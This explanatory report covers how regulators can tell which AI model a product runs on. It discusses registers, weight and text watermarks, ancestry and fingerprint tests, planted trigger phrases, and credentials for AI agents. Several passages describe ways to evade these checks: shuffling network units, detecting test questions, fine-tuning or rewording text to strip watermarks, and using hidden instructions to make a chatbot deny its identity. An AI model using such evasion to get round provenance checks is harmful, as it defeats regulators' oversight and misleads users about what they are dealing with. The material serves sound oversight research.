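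The best design depends on the government's goal. Public labels could discourage companies that care about their reputation from using Chinese models, and Anysphere was already considering a change after seven months of scrutiny from Congress. Officials would learn more about which models companies use from confidential lists that covered all models and from occasional inspections.

### Registers in China and the European Union

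A public register would collect this information in one place. It could have one entry for each model, which would keep it short but would not show who uses each one. Or it could have one entry for each deployment (each product or use), which would be far more informative but would need updating whenever a company switched models.

China's filing system does some of both. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has had to assess the service's security and file it with the internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had accepted 302 services, and its local offices had registered another 105 apps and functions that used an already filed model through an API. An app must also show users which model it uses, by name and filing number, whereas Cursor's customers had to learn from Fynn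 which model they were using.

The Chinese system does not cover AI that an organisation uses only internally. Officials also use its filing process to censor models, by checking that they give politically acceptable answers. Another country could copy the public display of model names without the political test.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must register a system before putting it on the market, and public authorities must register when they use one. Most private users do not have to register, so the database would not show which banks use a particular credit-scoring system. An entry describes what the system is for and how it works, but the provider does not have to name the underlying model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules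 for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, so there is little evidence yet of how well the database works.

Neither system would have given the House committees all the information they got from the three companies. A register like China's would probably include Airbnb's assistant, because the public uses it, but not the model that summarises support calls for Airbnb's staff. The European database would probably leave out both of these and Composer 2, because the Act does not generally treat customer service or programming as high-risk.

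## Identifying a model by testing it

Registers and bills of materials depend on companies telling the truth about their models. An investigator who doubts a company's claims can test the model. Fynn didn't need to test Composer 2 because Cursor's traffic contained the model's name, but most products don't send customers such identifying information.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a bank's chatbot runs on a banned open-weight model. An inspector with legal powers might obtain a copy of the chatbot's weights. If the bank rents the model from a host, the host's API may return the probability the model gave each word. An ordinary customer sees only the chatbot's answers. *AdaptPrint* (2026), which presents one identification method, calls tests that use a model's internal workings "white-box" and tests that rely on questions and answers "black-box".

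Whatever access investigators have to a model, they look for a fingerprint, a pattern that distinguishes it from other models. Most fingerprints arise by accident during training. When a developer plants one on purpose, researchers usually call it a watermark.

### Asking a model its name

Asking the chatbot which model it is will not reliably identify it, because a model cannot look up its own file name. It learns a name from examples in its training or reads one in the deployer's instructions. The bank could instruct the chatbot to call itself "Penny" and deny being anything else.

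Models also misidentify themselves without being told to. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) catalogued these errors, which include naming the wrong developer and linking to another model's documentation. Distillation is one suspected cause, because a student model may pick up its teacher's name along with its abilities.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried to get 16 models to misidentify themselves. They hid the question of which model was answering inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and asked up to three follow-up questions when the answer was evasive. MiniMax-M2.5 directly identified itself as another model in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate was 61% for Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, but only 11% for its successor, K2.6. Krishna and Jain suspect that developers have started training their models more heavily to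 identify themselves correctly. If so, wrong names will provide evidence of distillation less often.

Some models identify themselves more reliably than others. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials. Older models without this step were easily confused. If a chatbot calls itself Qwen, the regulator therefore has a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence whatever the answer, because the deployer can change it with one line of instructions.

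### Watermarks in the weights

One way for a developer to mark a model before release is to add a tiny amount to some weights and subtract it from others, following a secret random pattern. The changes are too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. To check a suspect model, the developer multiplies each weight by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and adds up the results. In an unmarked model the results roughly cancel out, but in a marked one the small changes all increase the total.

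*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods of this kind and finds some quite hard to remove. None reliably survives distillation or a determined attacker who combines several kinds of change. Researchers lack a standard way to compare how well watermarks survive realistic sequences of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning.

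The larger problem is that the developer has to act before release. As *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out, watermarking cannot protect models that are already public. There is also little sign that developers are marking new ones. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of 16 open models that were very popular or commonly used to make deepfakes, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. None of the reports mentioned a technique for tracing the model after release. Some developers may mark their models without announcing it, but regulators can't look for a watermark they don't know about.

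### Testing whether two models share a history

If the regulator has both sets of weights, it can usually identify a model without a watermark. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that relies on the order of the units inside a neural network.

Each layer has thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. If someone swaps two units and moves their connections with them, the model gives exactly the same answers. Training starts from random weights, which influence which unit ends up with which function. There is therefore no particular reason to expect unit 1 in one model to resemble unit 1 in another model trained from a different random start. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but leaves them in the same order.

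The test pairs each unit in the suspect model with the most similar unit in the original, using each unit once. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas unrelated models produce pairs in a jumbled order. Even with ten units, a random pairing has only about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of being in perfect order. The test measures how close the pairing is to perfect order and combines the results from all the layers into a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this strong if the models were independent.

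Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer's ordinary number format to record. One of the related models, Llemma, had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent, Meta's Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

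Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses two sets of numbers in each layer. Shuffling has to rearrange both sets in the same way, or the model stops working. The second test pairs the two models' units using one set, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the pairings agree. Unlike the first test, it has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but on 141 unrelated pairs of models its results were spread out as valid p-values should be, and on every related pair they were close to zero. It also works on models of different designs. For example, it showed which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

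Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method but from different random starts, and their tests found no strong evidence of a link between the two. So a company that happened to train on the same public text as Alibaba would probably be safe from a false accusation.

The test also treats a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because the student has its own weights. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, comparing the two models' weights would not reveal it.

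Other methods compare what happens inside two models as they process the same text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* follows the internal calculations from layer to layer and finds that derivative models stay close to their source's path, while models from other families take different paths. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal pattern that accompanies refusing a request to identify the origins of 76 derivative models with high accuracy. These methods produce a similarity score, so someone still has to decide how high the score must be for a model to count as a derivative.

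Comparing one suspect model with one banned model takes little computation, but mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues, and thousands of new models may arrive in a day. They add that current methods mostly assume a model has a single parent and cannot measure how much of a merged model came from each of its parents.

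### When the investigator can see probabilities

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If an API returns these probabilities, an investigator can calculate how likely the model would be to write a given passage.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect whether a suspect model descends from another, using the order of the original model's training data. Models memorise passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle the data, so a model trained independently should not have memorised the passages late in the original's shuffle any better than the rest. If the suspect model has, it probably descends from the original.

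The effect on any one passage is tiny. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they became unmistakable over many thousands of passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, and got a p-value of one in 100 million or less for all but six. The three versions with the weakest results had lost the traces of their origin, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of one Pythia model, which seems to have been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one stated.

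This test doesn't depend on a secret, and it works on models released without a watermark. But it requires a record of the training order, which only the developer has and may not want to share. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to publish its data could disclose part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so outsiders could check the result.

### Secret phrases

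An investigator who can see only a model's answers can identify it using a planted trigger. Before release, the developer trains the model to respond to a strange phrase with a particular reply, such as a random string of letters. Nobody would type the phrase by accident, and no unrelated model would produce the reply. If the bank's chatbot gives that reply to the phrase, it is almost certainly built on the developer's model.

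For a model that is already public, researchers can sometimes find a trigger instead of planting one. They use the model's weights to search for nonsense text that gets an unusual reply from it, then check whether the suspected model gives the same reply.

A missing reply proves much less than a correct one. Fine-tuning may have removed it from the model, or the bank's filters may have removed the phrase before it reached the model. The accused company also can't check the test unless the developer reveals the phrase, but after that anyone else using the model can block it. One solution would be for the developer to publish a hash of the phrase and reply when it releases the model, so that it could later show a court that it hadn't invented them afterwards.

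### Matching answers to a list of known models

Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, on the answers of many known models. LLMmap, a widely used example, sends the suspect model a fixed set of questions and finds the model in its database with the most similar answers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used LLMmap to test 24 model offerings from three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to provide access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The answers from 11 of the offerings looked more like those of a different model than those of the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from Zhipu. On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right, while the resellers' versions got about 37%.

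To check how reliable these results are, Zhang and colleagues set up six services of their own, three honest and three that secretly substituted another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services in 3% of tests and missed the substitutions in 5%. Even so, Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove" the claim that a service uses a particular model.

A classifier's result needs caution because it can only choose from its list. If the bank's model isn't in the database, LLMmap will still return the closest match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises returning only the closest match and proposes returning a set of possible source models, with a statistical guarantee. "One of these three" is less satisfying for a regulator than a single name, but it avoids false certainty when several related models give similar answers.

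### Comparing whole collections of answers

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer one question in many ways. A single different answer is therefore very weak evidence of a different model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares collections of answers instead.

An investigator sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, as do two from the suspect service, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other in only 9. The gap is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if both sets of answers came from the same model. The program then shuffles the answers between the two sets many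 times to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large.

The test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked version of a model, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

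*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative for investigators who can run the reference model themselves. For each prompt, they take one answer from the suspect model and about 100 from their own copy of the reference model, then rank the suspect's answer among them by the probability their copy assigns to each. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the suspect's answers consistently rank near the bottom across many prompts, it is probably a different model.

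These tests are useful for checking a declaration. If the bank says it runs an unaltered Qwen model, the regulator can test whether that is true. The tests are much less useful for enforcing a ban, because a lightly fine-tuned copy of the banned model fails the comparison just as an unrelated model does.

### A worked test of ancestry

To find altered copies, an investigator has to test whether two models are more alike than unrelated models would be. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give both models the beginning of a text and record whether the models produce the same next word. They avoid openings such as "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue in the same way. They also test unrelated "control" models to measure how much agreement to expect by chance.

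Suppose unrelated models pick the same next word on 50% of the chosen prompts. The regulator tries 500 prompts and finds that the bank's chatbot agrees with the banned model on 60% of them. If the true rate were 50%, the result would vary from one set of 500 prompts to another with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The regulator divides the difference by this figure:

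z = 0.10 / √(0.25 / 500) ≈ 4.5

A result at least 4.5 standard deviations above the expected rate would happen by luck about once in 250,000 tries.

This calculation treats the 50% as exact, but the regulator has to measure it too. With one control model and 500 prompts, the uncertainty in both figures lowers z to about 3.2, or one chance in 1,400. Nikolić and colleagues also require the suspect to resemble the banned model more than it resembles any of the controls, and they set stricter thresholds when there are more controls, because each extra comparison is another opportunity for a fluke. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005, and the bank's chatbot would still fail the test.

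The result shows that the agreement is very unlikely to be luck, but not what caused it. The bank's model might be a copy of the banned one, a model distilled from it, or an independent model whose developer used much the same training data. Two medical models built by different companies could agree often because both had learned medicine.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Zhu and colleagues tested CodeLlama, a programming model made from Llama 2, and found that its answers were less like Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models were.

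Using more prompts does not solve the problem. If the suspect agreed on only 52% of 5,000 prompts, z would be about 2.8, which is significant by the usual standard. But a difference of two percentage points could easily come from shared training data. Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on more than 600 small models. It identified 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. As they added prompts, the test identified more of the derivatives, but a larger share of its positive results were wrong.

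The test's accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of control models. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls on their more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the accusations were correct. A model that writes code will look suspiciously similar to another coding model if all the controls write prose.

### Copied mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), which is unrelated to Krishna and Jain's project of the same name, reports the best result so far using only a model's answers. Its method resembles how a teacher catches pupils who copy. Two pupils who both give the right answer may have studied, but if they keep making the same unusual mistakes, the teacher has good reason to suspect copying.

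The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam for AI models. It keeps a question if the source model confidently chooses the same wrong option however the options are arranged, and if an unrelated model rarely chooses that option. The best 40 questions become the fingerprint. The investigator asks the suspect model each question several times, with the options in different positions. The score is the share of answers that repeat the source model's mistake.

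Zhang and colleagues at Oxford tested this on 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. These gave 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. The method detected 87.8% of the related pairs when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated ones. In a second experiment, the suspect models had different instructions, played roles or looked up documents before answering, as models in real products do, and the detection rate was 93.5%.

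Four older methods detected between 7% and 19% of the related pairs in the first experiment. LLMmap, which had done so well at catching the dishonest resellers, detected 10%, and the test by Nikolić and colleagues detected 19%. LLMmap's earlier task was easier because the resellers' substitutes were known, unaltered models. When the Oxford researchers gave every model the questions as plain text, without the usual chat format, the best of the older methods improved to 82%. An error rate measured in one setting can therefore be badly wrong in another, so a regulator should measure it again on products like the ones under investigation.

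The Oxford result has limits. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's. The researchers set the 1% threshold using pairs of models whose history they already knew. Of these pairs, 672 were unrelated, so the threshold rests on six or seven false alarms. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. A bank's chatbot might refuse to answer exam questions because its instructions limit it to banking. The method counts a refusal as a mismatch, so a bank using a banned model would appear not to be using it.

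### False alarms among 10,000 products

Even a test with low error rates produces many false accusations if the banned model is rare. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 products, of which 2% contain the model. The test detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag 190 products that contain the model and 98 that don't.

| | Contain the model | Do not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
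| Products | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the test | 190 | 98 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |

The regulator flags 190 products correctly and 98 wrongly. About a third of the companies it accuses are innocent, even though the test wrongly flags only 1% of the products it should clear.

The result depends heavily on how common the model is. If only 0.2% of products contained it, the regulator would flag 19 correctly and about 100 wrongly. If 2% contained it and the test had LLMmap's 3% false alarm rate, the regulator would make 190 correct accusations and 294 wrong ones. Nikolić and colleagues report that 90% to 95% of accusations were correct, but most of the models in their collections were derivatives, so a regulator searching the whole market should expect to do worse.

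A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two tests had the same error rates and their errors were unrelated, retesting the 288 flagged products would leave about 180 correct accusations and one wrong one. But two tests that both compare answers can be wrong for the same reason, such as similar training data. Comparing weights is a much better second step, because models trained separately on the same data still have different weights.

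The regulator can also start with products it already has some reason to suspect, such as those whose makers have advertised jobs working with the banned model. The model will be more common among these products, so a larger share of the regulator's accusations will be correct.

### How changes to a model weaken the tests

A company may fine-tune or merge a model for ordinary business reasons and hide its origin without meaning to. The effects differ by method.

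| Method | Fine-tuning | Merging | Distillation | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | Can make it fainter | Dilutes it | Removes it, since the student has new weights | No effect |
| Ancestry test on weights | Little effect, even after long training | Makes each parent's share hard to measure | Shows no link | No effect |
| Secret phrase | May make the model forget the reply | May weaken the reply | Usually loses it, since nobody asks the teacher for it | Can block the reply |
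| Comparison of answers | Makes parent and child less alike | Mixes several parents' habits | Can leave a likeness without shared weights | Can change the wording or cause refusals |

A company that is deliberately hiding a model can also try to recognise the test questions and answer them differently, especially if the investigator can see only the answers. The Oxford method is vulnerable to this because its questions come from a public collection, and Zhang and colleagues recommend drawing them from private or more varied sources. A regulator could also test through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company doesn't know when it is being tested.

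Hiding a model's ancestry from someone who has the weights is harder. Zhu and colleagues replaced individual layers of a model with new ones trained from scratch to imitate them, and their second test still detected the connection. A company might avoid detection by retraining every layer, but that would take much of the work of building its own model.

### What would count as proof

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. A strong match between answers is enough to justify asking the bank which model it uses and demanding its records. An innocent bank would lose some time, but the mistake is easy to correct.

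A flag from a test should not be enough for a fine or an order to withdraw the product. Zhang and colleagues at Oxford say their scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement, and recommend checking them against licences, development records and other technical evidence. In an ordinary civil case, an American or English court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. A flag from the 10,000-product search would just meet that standard, since 66% of flagged companies did use the model, but courts that relied on the flag alone would rule against 98 innocent companies. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it could not convict on the flag alone.

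Courts could also misunderstand the p-value. If an expert says a match this close would happen by luck once in 250,000 tries, a jury may conclude there is only one chance in 250,000 that the bank is innocent. But the figure doesn't account for the possibility that similar training data caused the match, or for how many companies the regulator tested before it found this one. The expert should also give the test's error rates on comparable products, and say which control models the regulator used and whether it chose the questions and threshold before seeing the results.

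The best technical evidence is a comparison of weights, so a regulator enforcing a ban needs the legal power to demand them. It would also have to make sure that the bank hands over the model it actually uses. It can do this with the equality test, by running the weights it received with the bank's own instructions and checking whether the answers match the live chatbot's. A match on both tests, supported by download logs or emails, would make a very strong case.

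A wrongly accused company could clear itself in the same way, by letting an independent laboratory compare the weights privately. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show how it trained a model without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues report that these proofs still require far too much computation for large models.

Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, is much harder to prove. The Senate's defence bill also covers distilled models, but comparing their weights with the original model's shows no link, and similar answers have several possible explanations. The best evidence would be the original model's usage records, showing who asked it millions of questions and when.

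## Tracing AI-generated content and AI agents

A regulator can question a bank's chatbot, but when an unknown model writes an anonymous leaflet or makes a payment, the regulator has only the leaflet or payment to examine. Some AI companies now mark their models' output, and some AI agents carry credentials. Even without a mark, researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of text is AI-generated.

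### The basic test for a text watermark

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many steps several tokens would do equally well. A text watermark uses these choices to leave a pattern. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known scheme in 2023, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) summarises. At each step, the software slightly raises the probability of tokens on a "green list". The preceding text and a secret key determine the list, so it keeps changing and readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many tokens in a text were on them.

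Suppose each list contains a share γ of the vocabulary. A person writing without the key hits the list only by chance, so each word is green with probability γ. In a text of T words, the expected number of green words is γT, and the standard deviation is √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the text actually contains g green words, the test measures how many standard deviations that is above the expected number:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

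In a 200-word text, with half the vocabulary on each list, about 100 words would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If an investigator counts 130, z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Under a normal distribution, about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

The bell curve is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives about one in 75,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test raised more false alarms than theory predicts. An examiner whose result could deprive a student of a degree should therefore use an exact test.

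Short texts are much harder to judge. If 65% of the words are green, as in the example, but the text is only 50 words long, z falls to 2.1, and about one in 60 unmarked texts would score at least that high. Editing has a similar effect. If someone replaces half of the 200 words without knowing the key, the expected count falls from 130 to 115, and z is again 2.1. In practice z falls further, because changing one word also changes the green list for the words after it.

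### Text watermarks in use

Companies had little commercial reason to mark their text. OpenAI reportedly decided against it in 2024, partly because it might have reduced use of ChatGPT (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, *AI Watermarking*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act changed this by requiring providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December (Ball, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, 2026). The United States has no federal requirement, and California's law covers images, video and audio but not text, according to the think tank CEPA.

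Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. This method replaces the random number that settles each word choice with one calculated from a key and the last few words, rather than favouring a list of words. Overall, the watermark doesn't make the model favour "grey" over "overcast", but someone with the key can check whether the words fit the calculated numbers. Google also marks text from its Gemini app with SynthID, according to Search Engine Journal.

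OpenAI followed on 5 October with a method called textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, while API customers anywhere could switch the watermark on. OpenAI tested the detector on psychology texts, setting it to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. It found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

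TextGrain leaves part of each choice to ordinary chance, which makes the model less repetitive. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that under TextGrain's basic settings, some heavily edited texts contain too little of the watermark signal for any test to find, although an older kind of watermark would still be detectable in them. They also construct a simple scheme that keeps as much randomness without this weakness, so a better design may be possible.

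Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Polish and Claude translates it, the English version carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. An essay may have no detectable watermark if Claude only corrects its spelling.

Each company also has its own key, so a text without Claude's watermark could still come from ChatGPT. An investigator could run every company's detector, but each one adds false alarms. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of human texts would be flagged by at least one. A study for the European Commission (2026) judges these techniques by five criteria, one of which is whether a single detector for all providers is feasible. For now, OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations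 access to its detector because of the risk of errors.

### Why open-weight models escape

These watermarks are part of the software that chooses each token, which is separate from the model's weights. The weights only supply the probabilities that the software uses. A host can watermark every answer, but someone who downloads the weights can run ordinary software that leaves the watermark out.

A developer could instead train the model to favour certain words, so that the pattern comes from the weights. But the owner of a copy can remove the pattern by fine-tuning, just as they can remove a watermark in the weights themselves. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined opponent with full access to the model.

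Open-weight models also help people remove watermarks from hosted models' text. Someone can get an essay from Claude and have an open-weight model on their own computer reword it without adding a watermark. Text watermarks are therefore most useful for measuring how much people use the main hosted services when they have no reason to hide it, and they work poorly against a propagandist who expects someone to check.

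### Marks on images and video

Images have more room for a watermark than text because it is easier to change a pixel slightly than a word. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists Google's image watermark as more than 99% robust to common edits. Image generators can also attach a signed record of a file's history. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a C2PA record states where a file came from, how people edited it and whether they used AI. Altering the record breaks the signature, but a screenshot of the image doesn't include the record at all.

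Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how well these marks work on social media. In September they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen files contained machine-readable signs of AI. They uploaded the files to four platforms and checked a day later for automatic labels. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Overall, the platforms had labelled 61% of the uploads.

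When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone. The main exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. So a platform may label a video correctly and still remove the information the next platform would need.

The same team examined 500 public posts by hand. Among those found through searches on subjects such as war and elections, they identified 43 deepfakes (realistic but false images or videos), only 14 of which had a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes because they required clear signs of manipulation. But platforms seem to be improving. An earlier test in 2026, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that Instagram labelled only 14% of AI uploads, though the comparison is rough because that test used different tools.

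*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating every file without a provenance record as suspicious would work only if genuine photographs carried records too and websites everywhere preserved them. Otherwise, platforms would suspect genuine photographs taken on old phones. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from the truth of what it depicts. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged event, so a misleading picture can have a valid record.

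### Estimating how much of a collection AI wrote

Researchers can measure the share of AI-written text in a large collection of documents by using differences in how often people and models use certain words. Anthropic notes, for example, that AI models use "quietly" surprisingly often. This method doesn't require a watermark or a decision about who wrote any particular document.

Suppose "quietly" appears in 2 of every 1,000 sentences by people and 10 of every 1,000 by AI. If it appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, and α is the share that AI wrote, then:

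2(1 − α) + 10α = 4, so α = 0.25

AI wrote about a quarter of the sentences. The calculation doesn't show which ones, since people also write "quietly".

The full method uses many words at once. Researchers estimate how probable each sentence would be if a person had written it, P, and if an AI model had, Q. They treat the collection as a mixture, (1−α)P + αQ. As *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sets out, they then look for the α that makes the sentences they actually found most probable, by maximising

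Σ log((1−α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is each sentence in turn.

Researchers get P from documents known to be written by people, usually before chatbots became common. They get Q by having a model write or paraphrase similar documents. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) did this for peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess each other's papers, by giving a model the same instructions as the human reviewers. It then tested the method on collections with a known share of AI text. It doesn't classify individual documents because detectors are too unreliable.

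Liang and colleagues, who developed the method, estimated in 2024 that AI had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences. They later used it to estimate that, in late 2024, AI accounted for about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases, 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job advertisements. AI use has grown a great deal since then, so these figures are probably too low for late 2026.

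*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that earlier tests put the method's error below 3.5%. But that figure applies to collections for which the researchers had good examples of human and AI writing. People may pick up words from chatbots. If they started using "quietly" in 3 sentences per 1,000 and researchers still assumed 2, the method would estimate that a collection with no AI text was 12.5% AI-written. New models also write differently from old ones, so an out-of-date Q for AI writing can make the estimate too high or too low.

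The method is also a poor way to judge individual documents. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, the method classified 93.2% of test texts correctly, compared with 99.7% for a program trained for that purpose.

A company with a watermark key could make a similar estimate more reliably, because it knows which pattern to look for. If 50% of words are green in unmarked text, 65% in marked text and 53% in a collection, then about 20% of the collection is marked. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) develops more accurate ways to make such estimates. The estimates would cover only that company's models, but changes in people's vocabulary would not distort them. Governments could ask the main providers for these estimates each year without asking who wrote any particular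 text.

### What an agent's identifier would contain

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending emails or making purchases. A payment contains no text to test for signs of AI generation, so tracing an agent depends on credentials and records. For example, if a customer's AI travel agent, made by a small company, asks the customer's bank to pay an airline £300, a credential could help the bank trace the request.

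| Part | Example | What the bank could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The travel product, its version and the model inside | Block a version with a known fault |
| Instance | A number for this running copy | Distinguish it from thousands of identical copies |
| Responsible party | The customer, and the company that runs the product | Find out who must answer for a mistake |
| Permission | Pay airlines up to £300 until Friday | Refuse a larger or later payment |

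The instance number matters because many copies of the same agent may be working at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each copy its own identifier so that investigators can tell which one took each action. A model's name alone is what *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a partial identifier, which narrows the search to a group of agents without singling one out.

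*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for AI agents' credentials between developers and deployers. Developers would build the systems that issue credentials, and deployers would manage the credentials and renew them when an agent or its model changes. Each credential would expire after a set time, and the agent could not pass it to another agent.

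The bank would first verify the issuer's signature on the travel agent's credential using the issuer's public key, a number that can be used to verify the signature but not to create one. It would then check that the credential had not expired, that the issuer had not cancelled it, and that it allowed this payment. The agent would also sign the payment request with its own secret key, so a thief who copied only the credential could not use it.

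Software can copy an AI agent's secret key as well as the agent itself, which weakens the key as proof of identity. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that nobody can guarantee that an instance is unique without tying its identity to specific hardware. It adds that a credential can verify what an agent is but not what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same request.

For most legal purposes, it may be enough to identify the person or company behind an AI agent, which *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls "thin" identity. A "thick" identity would track an AI with its own lasting goals, so that the law could hold the AI itself liable. The paper describes thick identity as the more urgent problem, because sometimes no human is well placed to prevent harm. But thin identity is much easier to build, and a regulator monitoring how AI is used today can do a great deal with it.

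### Schemes in use and what they cover

Some partial schemes were already running at the start of 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites using a method called Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare promotes. The website can verify that the request came from OpenAI's product, but the signature does not identify the user. Visa has a related protocol that lets shops recognise approved shopping agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets a company give its agents identities in the same system it uses for its staff.

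Each scheme answers part of the bank's question. The website signature identifies the system, and Microsoft's directory helps a company keep track of its own agents. *AI Identity* found no technical standard that covers the whole chain from the person who gives an agent authority to the last agent that uses it. For example, the travel agent may hand the hotel booking to a second agent, which may use a third to pay. In late 2025 Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to tell whether identity schemes would work at scale.

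### What activity logs add

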